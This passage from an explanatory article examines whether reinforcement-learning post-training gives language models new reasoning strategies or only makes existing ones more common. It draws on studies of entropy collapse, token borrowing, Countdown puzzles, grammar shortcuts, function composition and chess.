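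$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $q(y\mid x)$ is the base model's probability of writing output $y$ for task $x$, and $R$ is the reward. $\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An output that has zero probability under the base model still has zero probability afterward. The probabilities of all correct outputs rise by the same factor, so if one correct solution starts out 100 times as likely as another, it remains 100 times as likely.

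This formula still allows rare solutions to become common. Suppose a task has only one correct solution and the base model writes it once in a million attempts. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal policy comes to write that solution every time. The formula never makes a correct solution less likely. The obstacle is that real training can only approach the ideal policy through a limited number of rollouts.

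The practical version of the argument deals with this. Language models give every output some probability, so Wu and colleagues count an output as supported only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, roughly the level at which it would turn up in a realistic number of samples. Below the threshold, the output never appears as a success and gets no direct reinforcement. It can still gain a little when training pushes failures down, because the probability taken from them goes to other tokens. Wu and colleagues prove a ceiling on that gain:

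$$\pi^{(K)}(y\mid x)\le \pi^{(0)}(y\mid x)\,e^{2\eta TK}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each update, $T$ the output length in tokens and $K$ the number of updates. They reason that a small enough starting probability remains negligible when multiplied by any fixed factor.

That is true in the limit, but it is less conclusive for an actual training run. If $\eta$ is one in a million, outputs are 5,000 tokens long and training lasts 1,000 updates, the factor is about 22,000. The proof therefore allows an output with a starting probability of one in a million to reach 2%, though nothing suggests that it would rise that far.

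The proof also assumes that the output is never sampled during the run and that training can adjust each token's score separately. But a neural network uses the same weights for every task. If training on easy problems makes a model more likely to check its totals, it will probably check them more often on hard problems too. A solution that was too unlikely to be sampled at the start may therefore become likely enough partway through the run. Wu and colleagues allow for this and describe how probability can spread to outputs whose probability was initially negligible.

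*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) offers some evidence that this happens. It follows 3,795 problems that a model failed in all of its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. Part of this is luck, because a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. But the average success rate on these problems also rose to about 49%, which luck would not explain. The training method used no answer labels, so the result may not carry over exactly to training with verifiable rewards.

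The support argument therefore establishes that training cannot directly reinforce a solution it has not sampled. Whether the solution later comes within reach depends on how probabilities move during the run, and that has to be measured. Wu and colleagues compared several trained models with their base models, using up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and usually fewer on other tasks:

| Trained model | Problems both models solved | Problems only the trained model solved | Problems only the base model solved |
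|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, since a problem that either model solves very rarely could fall in any column. The changes Wu and colleagues found when they followed a training run over time are harder to attribute to chance. On 675 olympiad problems, the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number no longer solved rose from 22 to 61.

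Training can nevertheless make a very rare success common. On one set of dice puzzles, the base model behind ProRL solved 2% within 8 attempts and needed 8,192 attempts to solve them all. A trained version solved them all within 32 attempts. Each answer is a fraction, so some of the base model's late successes may be lucky guesses, but the example illustrates how much training can raise a success rate that starts near zero.

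### Entropy collapse

Training also changes how varied the rollouts are. The usual measure of variety is *entropy*, $H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. A choice between two words has an entropy of 0.69 if they are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. *Entropy collapse* is a sharp fall in the policy's entropy during training, often early in the run. The rollouts in a group then resemble one another, so more groups consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures, and the model has less to learn from.

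It may seem strange that a reward which treats all correct answers alike should make a model prefer one of them. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, give a simplified formula that helps to explain it. Suppose the model chooses route $b$ with probability $q_b$ and then succeeds with probability $\mu_b$, and let $\bar\mu$ be its overall success rate. The average push that training gives to the route's score is

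$$q_b(\mu_b-\bar{\mu})$$

The score is the number that the model converts into a probability. Suppose a model writes solution A 40% of the time, solution B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Both solutions are correct, so $\mu_b$ is 1 for each, and $\bar\mu$ is 0.5. The push is 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B. After one update of size 1, A rises to about 50% and B to about 11%, so A is about 4.6 times as likely as B, up from 4 times. Later, when wrong answers have little probability left to lose, B's probability falls as A's rises.

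A better strategy can become less common in the same way. Suppose the common route works half the time and an uncommon one always works. If the model takes the uncommon route in 10% of its attempts, the push toward it is 0.045. At 0.1%, the push is 0.0005, which is ninety times weaker, and most groups will contain no example of the route.

D'Aliberti and colleagues support this explanation by showing that concentration arises because the model trains on its own samples, and that a right-or-wrong reward does not favour it by itself. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related pattern. As training continued, models increasingly wrote responses that were already likely under the base model, while the base model's original range of responses became less probable.

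Randomness in individual tokens is a poor guide to how widely a model explores. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each mathematics question and measured entropy both token by token and across the final answers. In a ProRL model, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after training, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A developer who tracked only token entropy might think that exploration was healthy, even though the model's final answers had become less varied.

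A fall in answer entropy is also ambiguous. Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so a model that always gives it, as developers want, has an answer entropy of zero. The model might still reach that answer by several methods. To find out whether training removes strategies, researchers have to compare the methods within the solutions or use tasks with several correct answers.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

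If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's most likely solutions more dominant, it should be possible to get the same benefit without training. *Power sampling*, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025, attempts this by raising the probability of each complete response to a power and sampling from the resulting distribution. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature instead favours likely tokens one at a time, so it may select a likely word that leads to unlikely sentences. There are too many possible responses to list, so power sampling repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each revision according to the new probabilities.

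In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, while power sampling gave no consistent improvement. On the 2025 problems, power sampling reached 13.8%, almost exactly the same as taking the most likely token at every step. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training across three pairs of models.

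The test is somewhat biased against the sharpening explanation because the sampler handled long solutions poorly. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A longer or more thorough search might do better, but this one did not reproduce the results of training.

Zhang and colleagues then used the trained model to choose some of the tokens as the base model generated text. At each step, the program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, it sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If they differed, it inserted the trained model's most likely token. The two models' top tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

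| What wrote the solution | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Share of the training gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | none |
| Base model, with power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | none |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| As above, with the base model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
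| Base model, with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The 90.5% estimate has a confidence interval of 77% to 109%. Across three model pairs on MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain.

The trained model opens nearly every solution with "Alright", whereas the base model often starts calculating at once. This first word can have a large effect on the solution because a language model continues whatever text came before. In the model's training text, "Alright" may often introduce long, careful reasoning, so the word works rather like a prompt.

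The later replacements work the same way. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so it affects every sentence after it. In one successful solution, the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809. The next token, borrowed from the trained model, was "Wait", and the base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice. Most tokens complete a step already begun, which is why the two models agree on so many. The solutions with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly double the base model's 3,248.

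Timing seems to matter more than the words. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per solution and the base model almost never did, but inserting it by rule cut accuracy by more than half. Opening with "Alright" and then inserting "Wait" at fixed points reduced accuracy to 0.3%. In a sample of successful solutions, only 2.6% of the replacements were opening or reflective words like these, while three quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

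These results suggest that the base model, which still generates 96% of the text, can carry out good solutions but rarely makes the decisions that lead to them. Training seems to teach it when to check a result or start a new line of argument. If elicitation only meant amplifying the base model's existing preferences, power sampling or choosing the base model's most likely tokens should have recovered most of the gain, and neither did.

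However, 4% of a 6,217-token solution is about 250 tokens. Hints of that length from a better solver could well contain the missing idea, as the hint about setting the clock to half past midnight did for the coding agent. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created reasoning the base model could never produce. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that the base model could already find most of these solutions. Together, the two solved 67.5%, which is a statistically significant improvement over the trained model but not over the base model.

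### Narrowing at the opening of a solution

If a few early words can redirect a solution, a model may lose a strategy simply because it no longer starts it. Zhou and Li tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model never found. They grouped the solutions by *entrance*, their term for the first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

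They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and drew 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles:

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The early improvement may largely reflect better formatting, because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs followed the required format. After step 50, pass@1 increased more than fivefold while the share of valid solutions found fell by two thirds. That share also fell in a separate series of models trained with GRPO, from 46.7% to 26.8%.

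Zhou and Li then tested whether the model had lost the ability to complete the missing solutions or had stopped starting them. They measured the probability the model assigned to valid solutions generated by a program. Between steps 25 and 275, the tokens up to the first operation became on average about 90 times less likely, while later tokens became only 1.3 times less likely.

They also gave the model the opening of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 \*". At step 275, the model completed a solution in a chosen group in 21.2% of attempts with this help and 1.8% without it. At step 50, the same help had led to success in only 11.3% of attempts, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. In 28 groups, the model had found solutions at step 50 but produced none in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, it completed solutions in these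 groups 53% of the time.

A test based only on repeated sampling would have counted those 28 as strategies the model had lost. But in Countdown, the first operation is a large part of the plan, because a puzzle with four numbers needs only three operations and just 6 to 10 tokens remain after the opening. On longer problems, Zhou and Li found that mistakes later in the solution become a second obstacle.

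In tests with 64 attempts per puzzle, some of the variety lost by step 275 could be recovered. Asking the model for a different method raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to only 12.5%, and a higher temperature raised it to 12.7% but somewhat reduced accuracy. Blending the weights of the network's upper layers with those from step 50 raised it to 15.2% without reducing pass@1. Drawing half of the attempts from the step-50 model raised it to 21.1%, but pass@1 dropped from 27.8% to 16.1%, which erased much of the gain from training.

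Similar narrowing occurs on ordinary mathematics problems. One question in the GSM8K benchmark asks how many cookies a baker made last year, given this year's total and a few adjustments. A 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After reinforcement learning, it set up an equation in 53 of 64 attempts and never worked backwards. Across six benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in this model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

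The effect depends on the training recipe. OLMo-3's developers trained its 7-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then on preferences between answers, and finally with verifiable rewards. The last stage raised average pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the variety of first calculations declined only slightly. The order of the stages may not explain the difference, because OLMo-3 also differs from the other models in other ways.

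d'Aliberti and colleagues provide a broader check. They built a benchmark of five kinds of task with many correct solutions, including graph colouring, programming and planning. Its checker reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem differ, which does not increase merely because a model is right more often. In Qwen2.5-3B, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons between the model before and after training, across the five kinds of task and three training algorithms. On the programming tasks, the number of problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

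This confirms the narrowing on a wider set of tasks, but it does not show where in a solution the narrowing occurs, because the study did not compare the beginnings of solutions with their later steps. In some of the tasks, such as graph colouring, a model might reach two different solutions by the same method, so a loss of solutions there does not necessarily mean a loss of strategies.

If the model narrows because it trains only on its latest samples, keeping older successes in the training data should help. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution a model had found and trained the model on all of them equally. Accuracy and variety both improved on average, which supports their explanation. But the store contains only solutions the model has already produced, so the method cannot help with a strategy the model has never sampled.

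## How reinforcement learning can build new strategies from known parts

A model may never produce a strategy even though it often produces each of the steps involved. The coding agent with the Tokyo invoice bug could write tests, change time zones and set clocks, but it never wrote a test that both changed the time zone and set the clock. If training rewards small combinations of steps on easier tasks, the model may later produce larger combinations that it could not produce at the start. Researchers have tested this mostly in small artificial worlds, where they control what the model knows before reinforcement learning and can check each step it takes.

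### Shortcuts in a rewriting grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe gave a model problems whose step-by-step solutions are too long to write down. Their grammar has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one, two or three different strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd* and *s* can become *iq*. To make a problem, a program starts from one letter and expands it several times, here turning *a* into *ndiq*. The model has to contract the string back into the letter:

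$$\text{ndiq}\to\text{qiq}\to\text{qs}\to\text{a}$$

Each step repeats the whole string before and after the change, and the model may write only 256 tokens. The step-by-step solution fits within this limit on Level 1, but is one step too long on Level 2, two steps too long on Level 3, and so on up to Level 5. To solve problems above Level 1, the model generally needs shortcuts. It can make two separate contractions at once, going from *ndiq* straight to *qs*, or collapse two successive contractions into one, going from *qiq* straight to *a*.

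The researchers first trained a small model from scratch on chains of random single steps, with no shortcuts and no goal. They then trained it by GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the target letter. Of the training problems, 60% came from Level 1 and 20% each from Levels 2 and 3. The test had 16 new problems at each level. Before GRPO, the model solved the following shares of them:

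| Attempts per problem | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.3% | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.8% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% |

The base model failed all 32,768 attempts at the problems on the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there is probably below about 1 in 11,000. After GRPO, the model solved problems on both levels within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on either level.

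Because a program can classify every step, the researchers could see how the model's approach changed. Early in training, the model succeeded mostly by single contractions. Collapsed contractions became more common from around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. Simultaneous contractions came later. By the end, most collapsed contractions followed rules the model had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it was no longer relying on chance to find a rule each time.

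The mix of training problems probably matters a lot. A model can first be rewarded for using a shortcut on a Level 1 problem that it might have solved anyway, and then have that shortcut available on a harder problem that requires it. This is consistent with the argument that training cannot reinforce what it never samples.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model about a hundred times larger. The task was to simplify logic circuits. Suppose one gate computes B xor B, and the next computes the xor of A and that result. Xor is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so B xor B is always false and the circuit outputs A. A step-by-step solution removes one gate per line, while a shortcut goes directly from A xor (B xor B) to A.

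Qwen3-4B's training data surely covered logic, so the researchers replaced the gate names with unfamiliar tokens. They taught the model what each token meant and how to remove one gate at a time, but demonstrated none of the shortcuts they later counted. After this training, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within a limit of 128 tokens, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. The four harder levels had 40 circuits each, and after GRPO the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used a valid shortcut and relied on no invalid steps.

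| Shortcut | Did GRPO training require it? | Correct uses after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 circuits |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three shortcuts, the part in brackets is always true or always false, whatever Y is. The model extended this idea to a case that training had never required. The fourth shortcut works for a different reason, and the model never found it.

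### Learning from failures as well as successes

*Rejection fine-tuning* (RFT) is a simpler way to learn from the same rollouts. It discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes word for word. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran it on the same grammar problems with the same reward. RFT improved faster at first but soon levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

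RFT also led the model to write many shortcuts, so their number alone doesn't explain why GRPO did better. Most of RFT's shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. The reward didn't check whether each step was valid, so a rewarded solution could contain invalid shortcuts. RFT then taught the model to copy the whole solution, including any invalid shortcuts.

GRPO also learns from the failures. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ successes, suppose that $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the $G-n$ failures contain some feature, such as a particular shortcut. Each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each failure one of $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. Adding these up over the rollouts that contain the feature gives

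$$k^+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}-k^-\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}=\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The square root on the right is positive, so the sign of the bracket determines the direction of the change. The feature becomes more common if it appears in a larger share of successes than of failures.

In a group of eight solutions with two successes, a valid shortcut might appear in both successes and one of the six failures. The bracket is then $1-\tfrac16=0.83$ and the total push is +2.9. If an invalid shortcut appears in one success and four failures, the bracket is $\tfrac12-\tfrac46=-0.17$ and the total push is −0.6. GRPO therefore makes the invalid shortcut less common, even though it appeared in a rewarded solution, whereas RFT trains the model to imitate both successes, including the one with the invalid shortcut.

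The formula leaves out the limit on how far a probability can move and the penalty for drifting from the base model. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, in principle, RFT would move the weights in the same direction as simple reinforcement learning if it had unlimited fresh samples and very small updates. In practice, RFT trains the model repeatedly on a limited number of solutions, so the model also copies their mistakes.

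Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO and RFT on arithmetic puzzles, such as filtering a range of whole numbers and adding up those that remain. GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on three sets of training problems, even though Chaudhry used 27 trial runs to tune RFT and none to tune GRPO. In that comparison, RFT drew all its samples from the base model. Drawing fresh samples from the current model over three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO draws new samples at each of its 300 steps and also learns from failures, so either or both of these differences could explain the rest of the gap.

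However, GRPO's lead over RFT does not by itself show that the model learned new strategies. With 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's base model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. Learning from failures made the model far more reliable on problems it could already solve. In the grammar, the same kind of learning helped the model keep shortcuts that let it solve new problems.

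### Composing learned functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that knows individual functions can learn to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string and gave them meaningless names, such as *func_16*, which removes repeated letters, and *func_15*, which puts each letter in quotation marks. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, then hid the definitions and trained it further on problems that gave only the function names and the input. They tested it on function combinations that had not appeared in this second stage.

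| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on problems that combine four functions also rose, from 1% to about 15%, although the model had trained on combinations of at most two. Training on single functions alone did not have this effect, so the model seems to need some reward for combining them.

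Yuan and colleagues also had another language model sort the responses to three-function problems by type of error. Without reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, models ignored the nesting in more than half of their responses and misread it in more than a third. After this training, the model never ignored the nesting, and its main mistake was getting an individual function wrong. This is better evidence of a new strategy than accuracy alone, because it shows that the model usually followed the right plan even when its answer was wrong.

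Their comparison over many attempts is harder to interpret. On problems with five functions, the trained model led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues read the widening gap as evidence of a new skill, but a gap can also widen this way between two models that differ only in how often they succeed. If one model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in 100,000, the gap is 0.1 points with one attempt and 62 points with a thousand, and it has almost disappeared after a million. The widening shows that 1,024 attempts are too few for the starting model to catch up.

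With enough attempts, the starting model could also solve most two-function problems. Training therefore made the model reliable at combining functions in a way it could already sometimes manage, and this skill carried over to longer combinations that it had almost never completed before.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary reasoning problems, joining two so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to invented functions. But a model that already solves 40% of such chains doesn't need to discover how to solve them, so the result is stronger evidence of generalisation than of discovery.

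### Rare moves in chess

Chess is a richer test than strings and circuits, which allow exact checks but interest few people, and researchers can still measure how likely a model is to choose each move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and finally trained them by GRPO on puzzles, rewarding them only when they found every move of the solution. To measure the effect of GRPO, they sampled 128 lines of reasoning for each position and estimated the probability of every legal move.

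On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often reinforced a wrong move the model already preferred, while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether GRPO had only exaggerated the model's existing preferences, as power sampling does. They raised the model's probabilities from before training to a power and compared them with its probabilities after training. The fit was only moderate, and the best power varied greatly between positions. Training had strengthened the preference for moves the model already favoured, but it had also changed how the model ranked the moves in some positions.

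The mixture of helpful and harmful changes may explain why pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models, and sometimes fell slightly, even though training steadily raised success on the first attempt. Only the smallest model in this comparison, with 20 million parameters, improved clearly on both measures. The models also learned to consider more candidate moves rather than look further ahead, and they struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

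Shen and colleagues describe the correct moves that emerged on hard puzzles as "nearly absent" before training. However, a model that chooses a move 4.9% of the time is more likely than not to play it at least once in 16 attempts, so the model could already find many of these moves, though rarely. The chess results are good evidence that training can make a model choose an option more often when it seldom did before, but weaker evidence that training can find an option the model would never have tried.

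### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

All of these runs included training tasks that the model sometimes solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with tasks that its model always failed. Sun, Cao and colleagues turned *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game in which players sort robots that carry coloured tape, into a small programming language that no model had seen before. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

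The model learned nothing from ordinary GRPO because every attempt failed and earned the same reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This let the model learn, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 fully correct. After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this *grokking*, a term for sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress.

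Correct programs could still appear during the plateau. Each training step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a correct one about every 13 steps. The more often a strategy appears in the rollouts, the more strongly training reinforces it, so a rare strategy spreads slowly at first and quickly later. A training curve can therefore rise sharply without any sudden insight.

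Partial credit did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where no program ever passed all its tests and training made no progress. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely related to the harder ones. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the harder family, but equally difficult puzzles about reading the tape as a number did not.

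If progress can stay hidden for hundreds of steps, some negative results may come from runs that ended too early. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported solutions to problems that the base model had failed under extensive sampling. The gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, in particular a set of puzzles with shapes made of letters. Wu and colleagues found that a ProRL model lost more problems than it gained overall, but a total across many benchmarks can hide a real gain on one of them. (BroRL, a later method, continues from ProRL with wider exploration.)

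In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with GRPO. Most often, and especially on mathematics benchmarks, first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rose while pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. This supports Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that the pass@k curves cross partly because researchers train and test on problems that base models can already solve.

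### Chaining attempts within a response

A model can also combine known skills by using them repeatedly in a single response. In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe a model that proposes an answer, checks it, revises it and checks again. This helps when the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Responses with more rounds of checking are then more likely to end with a correct answer, so training reinforces them and responses grow longer. The base model may have all of these skills but almost never combine them in a long, coherent response.

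Suppose each try has a 20% chance of success and the model always recognises a correct answer. A response with one try succeeds 20% of the time, one with five tries 67%, and one with ten tries 89%. But ten separate attempts by the base model also include a success 89% of the time. Retrying puts these attempts into one response and relies on the model, rather than an outside checker, to identify the correct answer, which is valuable for an agent that gets only one chance. Retrying solves problems that repeated sampling cannot only if the model learns something from a failed try, for example that an entire approach cannot work.

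Setlur and Kumar agree with the sceptics that much reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model already does. They attribute this to common training choices: response limits below about 8,000 tokens, narrow sets of problems and all-or-nothing rewards. In their earlier work, models rewarded for intermediate progress solved many problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, whereas models rewarded only for final answers rarely did. Partial rewards also led the model to new solutions in the *Manufactoria* experiments.

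### What the model must already have

Reinforcement learning can combine only the skills that a model already has. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown number puzzles. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35%. A model that had the same string training but lacked those basic skills failed completely.

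*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion using invented biographies. Its questions require a model to combine memorised facts with facts from a text it has just read. Models trained to imitate worked examples were 90% accurate on familiar kinds of question but only 18% accurate on questions about relationships absent from training. Accuracy on the unfamiliar questions was much higher when models first learned to use each source of facts separately and were then trained on the combined questions with reinforcement learning. Models that started with only one of these skills did not generalise well.

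A model that has the parts may still fail to build new strategies from them, depending on how it learned those parts. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions appeared in their grammar model's initial training. With few contractions, later reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts. Another version included as many contractions as a successful run but scattered them, so they followed one another less often. It did almost as badly as the version with few. The model apparently needed training on successive contractions before it could learn to compress them.

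A model also benefits from general habits such as checking and retrying. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) taught these habits to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using its own writing. They collected its correct and incorrect attempts at a problem, had it judge each one, and kept only the accurate judgements. They then combined the attempts and judgements into long examples in which the model tries, checks, tries again and ends with a correct answer. They trained the model to imitate these examples, then trained it with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested it on puzzles with four to six.

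| Preparation before GRPO | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Imitating the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| Imitating the stitched examples | 2.8% | 25.1% |

The stitched examples barely improved the score at first but led to the best final result. A developer who chose the starting model by its score would have picked the one that imitated DeepSeek-R1. That model did lead very slightly when Sprague and colleagues averaged over all their tasks, including unrelated ones such as long multiplication. This suggests that the habits helped most on puzzles that involve a lot of trial and error.

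Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, studied what happens when such habits are missing. They counted phrases that signal moves such as reflection and breaking a problem into parts. Qwen2.5-0.5B used none. When they trained it by GRPO on mathematics, its reward rose to about 0.3 and then collapsed to zero, while larger models that already used some of these moves improved. The collapse might have other causes, since the models also differed in size. But the small model reached about the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B when it was trained alongside a second model that selected its next move. The researchers had supplied the list of nine moves, so this method gave the model a strategy rather than having it discover one.

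More pretraining seems to help consistently. In the chess study, the models that predicted human moves best before reinforcement learning also performed best after it, and models that had trained on more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

The tasks must also be suitably difficult. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult for the model but not out of reach.

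### Whether a recombination counts as new

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the strategies are new. If a language model gives every possible output some probability, training has only made an unlikely combination likely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that training can increase coverage at a fixed number of attempts without adding a strategy, by making a strategy that was too rare to be sampled common enough to appear.

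The same researchers also compared strategies by sampling 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one for each of 240 questions, then having a language model group the responses by method. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method missing from the base model's 16. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, a much faster method that repeatedly halves the search range.

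Sixteen responses are too few to establish that a method is new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. Binary search is also a textbook technique, and the base model used it on another problem in the same benchmark. The difference was where the model applied it. Both sides can cite this example, since every part was familiar but the solution to this problem was different.

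Such combinations arguably count as new, since almost every strategy consists of known parts. A chess plan is a sequence of legal moves, and a mathematical proof uses accepted rules of inference. Even AlphaZero's untrained network could in principle have played a brilliant game by chance, so if a strategy counted as new only when the untrained network had no chance of producing it, AlphaZero would have discovered nothing. Yuan and colleagues count a skill as new if it combines existing abilities to solve problems that the model could not solve before.

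Part of the dispute is therefore about what "discovery" means, and stating the number of attempts resolves much of that disagreement. The grammar model's solutions on Levels 4 and 5 count as discoveries at 1,024 attempts per problem, while many of the chess moves would not count even at 16.

There is still a factual disagreement about how far a new strategy can be from the old ones. Sun and colleagues tested this with programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. After training on separate skills, their model solved 60% to 70% of problems for several pairs of skills it had never seen together, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever. The logic circuits showed a similar limit. The model extended its shortcuts to a closely related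 one but never found the one that worked on a different principle.

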